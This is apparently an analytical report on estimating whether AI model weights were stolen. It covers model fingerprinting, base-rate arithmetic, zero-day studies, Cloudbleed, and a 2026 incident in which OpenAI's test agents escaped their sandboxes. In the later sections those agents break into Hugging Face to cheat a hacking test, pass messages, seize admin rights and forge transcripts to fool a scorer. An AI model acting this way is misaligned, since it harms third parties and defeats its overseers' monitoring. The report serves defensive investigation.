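Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on 5 July that it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The accusers had also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, zhangxinyue (2025) reports for the technology site TMTPost. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations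 Against Pangu LLM* reports Huawei's answer that it had referred to other open-source code in accordance with the relevant standards. This plausibly explains the notice, because a developer can reuse the program that runs a model without reusing its weights.

It doesn't explain the correlation, but 0.927 is also less conclusive than it looks. Some models within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so the gap between Pangu and the next most similar pairs was small. The usual p-value for a correlation assumes the layers are independent, but neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, and two smooth curves can agree by chance much more often than that p-value suggests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) requires a fingerprint to look similar in a model's descendants and different in unrelated models, even when they share a design. Yoon and colleagues tested the first requirement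 well, but they tested the second on only a dozen models.

Later evidence is more favourable to this method. Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods on a public benchmark, where this one was right 99.6 percent of the time and their own was right every time. They also included Pangu in a wider comparison, but listed its origin as unclear and gave no verdict on it in their text.

Neither side made the dispute easy for outsiders to judge. zhangxinyue writes that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and The Decoder reports that the analysis disappeared from GitHub. The paper also accuses Pangu's developers of knowing misconduct, which no comparison of weights could establish. The South China Morning Post disclosed in its article on the dispute, *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*, that Alibaba owns the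 newspaper.

The correlation is serious evidence of a common origin, but a stronger test would be more useful than further argument. Both models are public, so anyone can run a test designed for models of different shapes, such as Zhu and colleagues' second test. Huawei could support its denial by releasing early saved versions of Pangu, which should show its weights developing from random numbers if the denial is true.

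Outsiders also cannot check a comparison with a secret model, because they do not have its weights. The owner might let a trusted examiner run the comparison in private. For the training-order test, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles in the training data.

### Theft or distillation

A rival can also imitate a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains a new model on them. Anthropic's complaint about mass accounts appears to describe this practice. Distillation may break the owner's terms of use, but it is not evidence that anyone exploited a flaw in the systems that hold the weights.

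A stolen copy and a distilled model can look alike from outside, since both answer like the original. Zhang and Goldstein cite research that found even models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. The weights differ more clearly, because a distilled model normally starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent of the model it learned from.

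| Test | Stolen copy after further training | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | No match | No match |
| Comparison of weights | Match | No match |
| Order of training data | Usually a match | Uncertain |
| Secret keys and responses | Match, unless training erased them | Normally no match |
| Similarity of answers | Usually similar | Usually similar |

The training-order test may not distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled model. A low p-value shows only that the suspect is not independent of the owner's training run, and a distilled model is not independent of it either. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that a model's own text can carry traces of its training order, so a new model trained on enough of that text might pick them up. Until someone tests this on distilled models, an owner should not treat a positive result as proof that the weights were stolen.

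Secret keys should better distinguish a stolen copy from a model trained on the original's answers. Someone collecting ordinary answers is unlikely to send a random secret key by chance, so the new model's training data probably won't include the response to it. If the suspect model gives the correct responses to several keys, it probably contains the owner's weights.

The owner's request logs can also help. Distilling a large model takes a great many answers, so the logs should show accounts that collected them. If a rival's model was clearly distilled from the owner's but no accounts seem to have requested enough answers, the rival may have generated them with a stolen copy. This would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove theft, because the answers could also have come from customers' published texts or a partner's service.

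### The copy that nobody shows

All these tests need a file, a service that accepts requests, or at least some text to examine. Criminals who want to sell a model have to show it to buyers, and a company that builds a product on stolen weights has to let customers use it. But a state intelligence service could use the model for years to write software, analyse documents or train its own systems without giving the owner anything to test.

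A service with a stolen copy could even publish a new model without exposing the theft. If it distilled the copy in private and released only the result, the new model's weights would not match the original's, and the owner's logs would have no record of the distillation requests because they never reached the owner's servers.

Searching is still worthwhile because parts of it take little effort. The company can compare newly published models with its own, send a few secret keys to suspicious services, and repeat both from time to time, since a copy may surface long after the theft. Finding nothing is some evidence that nobody stole the weights to sell or publish them, but very little evidence that no state stole them to keep.

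## How likely unseen exploitation is

A company can search its logs, disks, traffic totals and the open internet, find nothing, and still not know how worried to be. That depends on the base rate p, the chance before any search that somebody exploited the flaw, and on the search's detection probability d. If the search raises no false alarms, the chance of exploitation after finding nothing is

```
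p × (1 - d) / (p × (1 - d) + 1 - p)
```

The numerator covers the cases in which there was an intruder and the search missed them, and the denominator adds the cases in which there was none.

| Base rate p | Detection probability d | Chance of exploitation after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% |

In the second row, the search barely changes the probability that somebody got in. In the third, a mediocre search still leaves that probability at nearly one in four. To lower it from a base rate of 30 percent to below 1 percent, the search would have to catch about 98 percent of intruders.

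The same formula is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, and finding nothing multiplies those odds by (1 - d). Each further search that finds nothing multiplies them again by its own (1 - d), as long as the searches would miss exploitation for unrelated reasons.

Searches of different logs often fail for the same reason. Suppose a company searches its login, file-read and network logs, and each search has a 60 percent chance of detecting an intruder. If the failures are unrelated, an intruder escapes all three searches in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, of cases. Finding nothing in any of them then lowers the chance of an intrusion from a base rate of 5 percent to 0.3 percent. Now suppose instead that all three logs begin when 40 percent of the vulnerability window has passed, and that each would reveal any later intruder. Each search still catches 60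 percent of intruders, but all three miss the same ones. Finding nothing in the first search lowers the chance to 2.1 percent, and the other two searches don't lower it further.

Sources can share blind spots other than a short retention period. An intruder with administrator rights may have been able to alter every log, or investigators may have started every search from the same wrong date. Before counting a new source as extra evidence, investigators should ask which intruders it would reveal that the earlier sources would miss.

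### How long attacks ran before anyone noticed

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for past zero-day attacks in data from their employer, the security company Symantec, which had records of the programs customers had downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008. They started with publicly known flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and looked up when each file had first appeared on a customer's computer. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, attackers had used that flaw as a zero-day.

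"Before We Knew It" (2012) identified 18 flaws that were exploited before they were disclosed, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. These are minimum figures, because an attack may have begun before the records did or on a computer outside the sample. At disclosure, logs kept for 90 days would not cover the first 222 days of an attack of average length.

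Most of the attacks were also very small. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the malicious files appeared on at most 102 of the 11 million computers before disclosure, and for four of those flaws, they appeared on only one. A file's presence shows an attempted attack, which may have failed. An attack on a single AI company could be just as rare.

The study also includes a measured detection probability, which is unusual. Symantec's analysts had listed 31 zero-days for the same years by other means, and the automated search found only seven of them, or 23 percent. (The yearly counts in the paper add up to 43, which would make it 16 percent.) The search missed attacks through websites, attacks hidden in documents, and malicious files that changed with every copy. Bilge and Dumitras had 32 billion download reports, so a company that puts its own detection probability at 90 percent should be able to explain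 why it would do so much better.

The small overlap between the two lists suggests that many attacks were on neither. If the lists were independent samples of all the zero-days in use, the total would be about 31 × 18 / 7, or 80, and nearly half of these would be missing from both lists. This estimate is rough. Both lists came from one company, which probably makes it too low, but the automated search could not detect some kinds of attack, which could make it too high.

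### How often someone else finds the same flaw

An attacker can carry out a zero-day attack only after finding the flaw. Researchers have therefore tried to measure rediscovery, when two parties independently find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the RAND Corporation, examines 207 exploits, which are programs that use a flaw. A private research group whose products governments use, called BUSBY in the report, collected them between 2002 and 2016. Analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching public sources for signs that somebody else had found and disclosed it.

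The average flaw stayed unknown to the public for an estimated 6.9 years after BUSBY found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of a stockpile that would become public between regular checks. The median share was 5.76 percent for yearly checks and 0.87 percent for checks every 90 days. Over the 14 years, the share was about 40 percent.

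The two best-known figures, an average life of 6.9 years and a yearly disclosure rate of 5.76 percent, are hard to reconcile. The 6.9-year estimate assumes that a flaw is equally likely to become public in every year of its life. Under that assumption, it implies a 13.5 percent chance of disclosure each year, more than twice the published rate. Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws each calculation included. The life expectancy is based on 127 flaws and excludes those of uncertain status and those that disappeared when a developer rewrote the code. The yearly rate includes both groups in the stockpile, which makes disclosure look rarer.

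Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, welcomed RAND's report as "cold hard data" in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Böck, an IT security writer, considers the data too weak to support the report's main conclusions. Outsiders can't check the data because RAND published only summaries, and 20 to 30 exploits had been removed as too sensitive. BUSBY also had an interest in the result, because its business is keeping flaws secret and a low rediscovery rate is an argument for doing so.

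Böck's most important objection is that the study set out to estimate how often an adversary finds the same flaw, but could only count flaws that became public. Ablon and Bogart admit that treating the two as similar is "a weak assumption". For our purposes, 5.76 percent is therefore closer to a lower bound than an estimate, since a hostile agency that found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret would not appear in the count.

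*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how many of more than 2,600 flaws in four widely used programs had been reported by at least two different parties. Nearly all the flaws were rated high or critical, and others can largely check the records it used.

| Program | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser), 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | Not given here | 14% |
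| Android (phone system), 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | About 3.5% |

The overall rate was 12.7 percent. These figures were revised after a critic found a serious error in the first version. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a blog, checked the 468 Chrome records that the researchers had counted as rediscoveries and found that most were duplicates produced by Google's own automated testing. It estimated that only about 45 were genuine, which would give a rate of 1.3 percent.

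Herr and Schneier conceded the error in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) and expected the Chrome rate to fall to between 6 and 9 percent. The team then checked the duplicates by hand, limited the data to the version of Chrome that most people use, and arrived at 10.8 percent. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The revised study still counts a flaw if Google's automated testing and an outside researcher both found it. That seems right for our question, because an attacker can run automated tests too.

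The method also misses many rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only between the first report and the public announcement, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. A flaw that stays open for years gives others far longer to find it. Like RAND, Herr and colleagues could not count people who found a flaw and told nobody.

The one small sample from a real secret stockpile comes from 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack tools attributed to the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that one of the five serious flaws in the leak had already been found in use by someone else and repaired. They warn against reading much into this 20 percent rate, because it rests on only five cases, chosen by whoever leaked them.

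### From rediscovery to a base rate

None of these studies measures p, the chance that somebody exploited a particular company's flaw before the company found it. An investigator can build a rough estimate from two parts:

```
p = chance that someone else found the flaw during the window
    × chance that a finder then used it against this company
```

For a one-year window, the chance that someone else found the flaw might be 13.5 percent, the rate implied by RAND's estimate of a vulnerability's life expectancy. If one in three finders would have used the flaw against the company (an invented figure), then p, the chance that it was exploited, is 4.5 percent. For a three-year window, the chance that someone else found it rises to 35 percent and p to about 12 percent.

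A much lower starting point would be the share of all recorded flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which the security firm VulnCheck put at about 1.4 percent in 2026. That figure includes attacks that began only after disclosure, which would make it too high as an estimate of p for an average flaw, but it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. An average flaw is also a poor comparison, because most recorded flaws give an intruder very little or are in products that few attackers care about. The flaws that attackers use most differ from the average one, as the title of Schneier's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) indicates.

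For a company that holds valuable model weights, most adjustments to the 1.4 percent figure raise it. A capable state may search for flaws in the products the company uses, and may save a zero-day for such a target. It may attack so few machines that the attack never appears in any statistics. An investigator should raise the estimate further if the flaw was reachable from the internet and provided a short path to the weights.

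Some corrections lower the estimate. Outsiders can study a browser or an open-source library for as long as they like, but they can only probe a company's private software over the network, where failed attempts may attract attention. Rediscovery rates for Chrome are therefore probably too high for a mistake in an internal permission system. Someone who found the flaw may also never have used it, or may have used it against somebody else. CyberSecPolitics' *Did not ever look at the data* (2017) suggests that a perfect study of rediscovery would find a multi-dimensional problem with no single rate. An investigator is better off using a range, such as 5 to 20 percent, and checking whether the decision changes within it.

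### Old flaws that AI can now find

The studies of rediscovery date from a time when few people had the skill to find a serious flaw and turn it into a working attack. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to write an exploit for a flaw they had already found. In the Hacktron case, a newly released model produced a working attack in about three hours.

Easier discovery affects the estimate because more people can find a given flaw, and they are more likely to find the same ones. Herr and colleagues similarly argued in 2017 that when an automated testing tool is widely available, malicious parties are more likely to use it too. Even before AI, two teams discovered Heartbleed within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for two years. If thousands of people run the same model on the same public code, such coincidences should become common.

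The chance that someone else found the flaw first therefore depends heavily on when a capable model became available. Suppose a flaw was open for 26 months, and a model that could find it was on sale for the last two. As an invented example, say the chance of someone else finding it was 6 percent a year before the model's release and 10 percent a month afterwards. That chance comes to about 12 percent over the first two years and 19 percent over the last two months, or 28 percent overall. The investigation should concentrate on the last two months because they carry more of the risk and are the most likely to have surviving logs.

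If the company had run the same model on its own code in the first week, outsiders would have had a head start of only days, and the total would have stayed close to 12 percent. For a window that closed before any such model existed, the older rates still apply. When flaws are easier to find, the share of them that are exploited can also be misleading. If defenders use AI to find and record many more harmless flaws, the share may stay flat while the number of attacks grows.

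### Cloudbleed: estimating harm from a 1 percent sample

In February 2017, the internet company Cloudflare had to use incomplete logs to estimate the harm from a software flaw, and it published how it did so. Traffic to its customers' websites passes through its servers, where a program can modify the pages. When a page ended with a certain kind of faulty code, a new version of this program read past the end of the page in the server's memory and added whatever it found there, including data from other customers' traffic, to the page it sent out. The flaw, nicknamed Cloudbleed, was open from 22 September 2016 until 18 February 2017.

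Cloudflare's *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017) describes three sets of records, each with a different blind spot.

| Record | Period searched | Sign of an attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent sample of individual requests | 8–18 February | More than 1,000 requests for one leaking page, from one address or from many | Only Cloudflare's own tests |
| Hourly totals for each site | 22 September–8 February | Unusually many requests or much data per visitor | Nothing found, but the data was noisy |
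| Program crashes | Whole window | More crashes than ordinary visits would cause | Nothing found |

Cloudflare tested the sample before relying on it. It had requested a leaking page on a test site 31,874 times while checking its repair, and 316 of these requests were in the sample, almost exactly 1 percent. The large responses from before the repair were also easy to distinguish from the small ones after it. This is good evidence that the search would have found heavy use of the flaw. But somebody who sent only 100 requests would have been below the threshold, and would have had a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the sample at all.

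The search's overall chance of detecting an attacker depends on how the attacker would have behaved. The sample covered about 7 percent of the window. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it would have revealed 90 percent of the attackers active in those ten days, and that the coarser records would have revealed 20 percent of those active only earlier. The search would then have had about a 25 percent chance of detecting an attacker who came once, at a random time, so finding nothing lowers the probability of such an attack only from a base rate of 5 percent to 3.8 percent. If the attacker would have kept collecting data until the repair, the chance of detection is 90 percent, and the same base rate falls to 0.5 percent.

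Cloudbleed leaked random scraps of data, most of them useless, so an attacker had strong reason to keep collecting them, and the repeated attempts would probably have shown up in Cloudflare's records. This makes Cloudflare's belief that nobody exploited the flaw fairly convincing. A thief who has copied a model's weights has no such reason to return, so a company with the same records could conclude much less about whether its weights were stolen.

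Ordinary visits also triggered the flaw, so it leaked data even without an attacker. Cloudflare estimated from its logs that the flaw leaked data 1,242,071 times, just over half of them in the last five days, after the company began using the new program more widely. It examined thousands of leaked pages that search engines had stored. The average leak contained 0.44 cookies, which can let someone take over a user's session, and 0.04 login tokens. If the stored pages were typical, the total was roughly 550,000 cookies and 50,000 tokens. More than half of the leaks went to search engine crawlers, which limits the harm but does not remove it, since anyone could read the stored copies.

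The sample contained no passwords, but Cloudflare rightly cautions that some may still have leaked. Its stated accuracy implies a sample of about 2,650 pages. With no passwords in that many pages, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, as many as 1,400 of all the leaks would have contained a password.

Cloudflare also gave customers a way to estimate their own risk. It assumed that each leak exposed one customer's data, and that a customer's chance of exposure was proportional to its traffic. A site with a billion requests a month should then expect about 112 leaks. More than 99 percent of customers had fewer than 10 million requests a month and should expect less than one leak, which Cloudflare summarised as no data leaked. That summary is too strong for the larger sites in this group. A site with 5 million requests a month should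 expect 0.56 leaks, which means a 43 percent chance of at least one if leaks occurred at random.

Cloudflare had search engines delete more than 80,000 stored pages to protect its customers. Dark Reading's *Cloudflare Breach Had Potential to Be Much Worse* points out that this also deleted evidence of what had leaked, so outsiders had little to check Cloudflare's figures against. The deletions were necessary, but Cloudflare could have first given an independent examiner a protected copy of the pages.

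### Acting on a small probability

Cloudflare advised affected customers to cancel their session cookies and replace their login tokens, without waiting for proof that anyone had misused them. A company that may have lost its weights cannot cancel the stolen copy, but it can still limit what an intruder does next:

- **Replace credentials.** New passwords, keys and tokens lock out an intruder who copied the old ones.
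- **Rebuild systems.** Clean machines remove hidden programs that would let an intruder return.
- **Retire and re-encrypt copies.** Deleting unneeded copies leaves fewer to steal. New encryption keys protect the others from someone who stole the old keys but not the files. Neither step affects files that have already left, which the old keys will still open.
- **Revise risk assessments.** An assessment may rely on monitoring users, blocking dangerous requests and banning accounts, so the company should work out what follows if somebody runs a stolen copy without these safeguards.

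A step is worth taking if its cost is lower than the loss it would avoid, multiplied by the probability that the loss is a real prospect. It therefore pays above a threshold:

```
threshold = cost of the step / loss it would avoid if the event had happened
```

The following example is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. A company starts with a base rate of 20 percent for exploitation. Its search has a detection probability of 60 percent and finds nothing, which leaves 9.1 percent. It estimates that 30 percent of such intruders could have reached the weights, and that half of those would have copied them. The chance that an intruder had access is then 2.7 percent, and the chance of theft 1.4 percent. (A thief probably leaves more traces than an intruder who only looks around, so the real chance of theft may be lower.)

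| Step | Event that makes it useful | Chance of the event | Cost, $ million | Loss avoided, $ million | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace credentials | Exploitation | 9.1% | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4% |
| Rebuild systems | Exploitation | 9.1% | 2 | 60 | 3.3% |
| Retire and re-encrypt copies | Access to the weights | 2.7% | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| Revise risk assessments | Theft | 1.4% | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3% |
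| Delay the next model until it has safer storage | Exploitation | 9.1% | 75 | 500 | 15% |

The first four steps are worth their cost, and would be even if the probabilities were half as high. The company can start them once it has preserved the evidence, without waiting for the investigation to end. Delaying the model is not worth the cost at a 9.1 percent chance of exploitation, but it would have been at the original 20 percent, so the search changed a decision worth 75 million dollars. A search with only a 20 percent chance of detecting exploitation would have left the chance of exploitation at 16.7 percent, and the company should then have delayed the model.

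The losses are much harder to estimate than the costs. They should include harm to people outside the company, such as attacks by criminals using the stolen model. A company that counts only its own lost sales will set its thresholds too high. The value of each step can also depend on the others. New credentials, for example, protect less on a machine where an intruder's program can read them, so a real calculation should compare combinations of steps.

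There is thus no single probability at which a company should start to treat its weights as stolen. A 1.4 percent chance of theft is too small to justify abandoning a model, but the company's risk assessment should still include it. The company should also keep a running total for each model, because the risk looks small when each flaw is investigated separately. If a company closes ten such windows over a model's lifetime, each with an independent 1.4 percent chance of theft, the chance that somebody has the weights is about 13 percent.

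## What investigations at AI companies found and missed

The detection probabilities in these calculations were invented, because companies rarely publish enough about an investigation for anyone to judge how much it would have caught. A 2026 incident at OpenAI is a partial exception. Two companies, a security firm, two research organisations and several volunteers each examined part of it, and some found things that others had missed.

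The intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents, models that work on a task by themselves and can run commands on a computer. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well they could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. They found flaws in Artifactory and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research machines.

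### Three signals before the alert

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI says the agents first successfully used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May. The alert that led the company to stop the tests came 54 days later, on 19 July. Three earlier signals had reached someone at OpenAI.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance |
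| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search for network services that answer | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of Artifactory | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and they rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity by Artifactory's internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

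The agents first gained administrator rights over Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, and the monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders identified the message board, but they may have been less alarmed because some hacking is expected in a test of hacking skill.

The probability of detecting an intrusion is the chance that a trace raises an alert multiplied by the chance that somebody understands the alert. If a company's tools flag 90 percent of intrusions, but staff recognise only one in three of those flagged, the company detects 30 percent of intrusions. A company that tests only its tools will overestimate its probability of detection.

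The repair on 5 and 6 July closed the flaw that OpenAI knew about and, as a side effect, cleared the message board. The agents found another way out and were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service started.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 secrets (stored passwords, keys and tokens), took full control of a server and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report any tampering with them, but an investigator should put less trust in the sensors' records from that afternoon onwards.

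OpenAI now runs monitors that read the agents' written reasoning. It says these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI also says it used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the monitors in use include those improvements, their success on this incident is a poor guide to how well they would detect a different one.

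### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI models to sort through the log in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines.

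*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of this record came from the intruding agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from this machine while it was cutting off the attack, then matched them with its own records.

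The total of 17,600 is a minimum because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover. The agents also used other routes. In one case, according to OpenAI, they retrieved Hugging Face data through a public website-screenshot service. A careful human spy would probably have left no such log, so this reconstruction is weak evidence of how much of a quieter theft Hugging Face could have traced.

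Hugging Face stores private models for many customers, and its timeline is the clearest public statement about models in this incident. The company says the only customer content OpenAI's agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. OpenAI, drawing largely on records of what its agents did, reports that they took four private code repositories and many credentials, but it doesn't mention any customer's model. The two companies' accounts are consistent but not fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's review.

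### The account that linked the two investigations

For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI did not know that they were investigating the same intruders. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had stored files on a public platform, which the report calls Organization 1, using a login that its owner had accidentally exposed. OpenAI preserved the files before removing them from public view. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this was how OpenAI found out that it was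 responsible for the break-in.

Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Three shared items made a coincidence very unlikely. A company that suspects theft of its weights can likewise send distinctive items, such as account names, addresses and file hashes, to its cloud providers and partners and ask them to search for matches. It should include items that look minor, since OpenAI's name was in Hugging Face's records before OpenAI knew to ask about it.

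### What the outside examiners could see

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company; METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities; and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

| | CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers | Independent assessment, without payment |
| Subject | What the agents did on both companies' networks, and the effect on others | How the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated |
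| Period | Not published | 26 June to 13 July |
| Excluded | Not published | The extent of the security compromise, the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation |
| Result | OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings | A long public report, after redaction by OpenAI |

METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine the extent of the compromise, which includes whether an intruder could reach the weights. The period they reviewed also ended six days before the agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster. CrowdStrike's task may have covered both the extent of the compromise and this later access, but OpenAI has not said which findings the firm checked.

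METR and Redwood were unusually open about what they could not see. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices, where the researchers could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way is a poor method for finding anything unknown. On the third visit OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The researchers say the extra data led them to revise their report significantly.

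They also tested how complete the new set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, though even tracing all 100 messages could not have excluded a gap of about 3 percent. An investigator of possible weight theft could similarly pick 100 known server restarts and check that the file-read log has an entry for each.

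The agents falsified some of the records. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they developed a way to display one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. Every case they found was a small and obvious trial, but they could not rule out better forgeries. The agents may also have altered the message board, because OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after the agents had gained rights that probably allowed them to edit it. The researchers thought significant changes were unlikely.

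The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. Hugging Face avoided part of this problem by using a model from a developer other than OpenAI. Investigators who have to rely on AI could give the same records to two unrelated models and read the passages where the models disagree.

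### What outsiders found later

In late August, after OpenAI's report, researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found that AI agents had turned DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, into another message board. Von Arx heads the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 invented names over six weeks. They exchanged test answers and discussed how to get around their sandbox restrictions.

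Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, soon gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Fortune (2026) had reported at least 12 more sites the day before.

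Wiedermann-Möller then found signs of an earlier approach to Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed that on 13 May an agent used an exposed login token to look for a file there. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the agents took over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to map the network, though nothing indicated that it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had privately told Hugging Face about the newly reported activity.

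The same Reuters report covers RubyGems, a public store of software packages that the agents had also affected. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff did not realise that the company's AI was responsible until after Nightingale found the activity.

| Early statement | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| 21 July: all evidence suggested that the agents were looking for test solutions | METR and Redwood found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked |
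| 28 July: OpenAI had identified no other activity of similar severity or scale | Outsiders found the wiki, the RubyGems activity and a dozen or more other sites |
| 26 August: on 13 May, an agent used one exposed token to look for a file | Outsiders reported two hijacked accounts and apparent probing |

The July statements come from OpenAI's first published account (OpenAI, 2026) and a later update to it. The second statement may still be literally true, because OpenAI was comparing other activity with the takeover of a whole platform, and writing on an open wiki is much less serious. But it is hard to call 18,000 messages small in scale, and a reader in July would not have expected them. OpenAI had limited its statement to its "review to date", a qualification that deserves as much attention as the finding.

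The outside volunteers had much less information than OpenAI, but they searched in different places. OpenAI followed the traces from an alert, while the volunteers searched the public internet for signs of the agents' habits. The volunteers could also be wrong about who was responsible, because anyone could imitate the agents once their names and phrases were public. Traces dated before the publicity are therefore better evidence. A specialist at the security firm SentinelOne said the 13 May probing matched the agents' known conduct "to a tee".

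A company investigating whether its weights were stolen should use the first description of an incident to start another search. It should list the intruder's accounts, tools and habits, and look for them in every surviving record from before the supposed start of the vulnerability window. In this case, the search would have had to go back at least two months before the main attack.

### Whether the weights could have left

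OpenAI's 37-page report includes a detailed timeline but does not say whether the agents could have reached any model's weights or whether any weights left. It mentions weights only in describing the response. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of unreleased research models that drove most of the attack and had locked down their weights, except for one saved version that it found and shut down on 29 July. It also moved this family's saved versions to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began to change their encryption keys. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, stayed in public use. In a shorter blog post published the same day as the report, OpenAI also promised tighter control over access to weights.

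The report states that the incident had no impact on customer data or on the functions and availability of OpenAI's products. Copying model weights would affect none of these, so the statement does not rule out theft of the weights.

The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should demonstrate that the AI did not copy itself to somebody else's computer, and that companies should have to do this after every such escape. The post acknowledges that such a copy doesn't seem all that likely. It asks for as much evidence as possible to convince independent experts, which is a reasonable standard because no company could prove with certainty that no copy was made. The table compares this demand with what OpenAI has published.

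| Evidence an expert would want | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Which storage areas the 956 secrets could open | The number of secrets and a few examples |
| Reads of weight files by unexpected accounts | Nothing |
| Total data sent out of the research systems | No total |
| Signs that other people used the openings the agents had made | Nothing specific |
| What happened to the weights afterwards | For the unreleased research models: restricted storage, fewer copies and new encryption keys |

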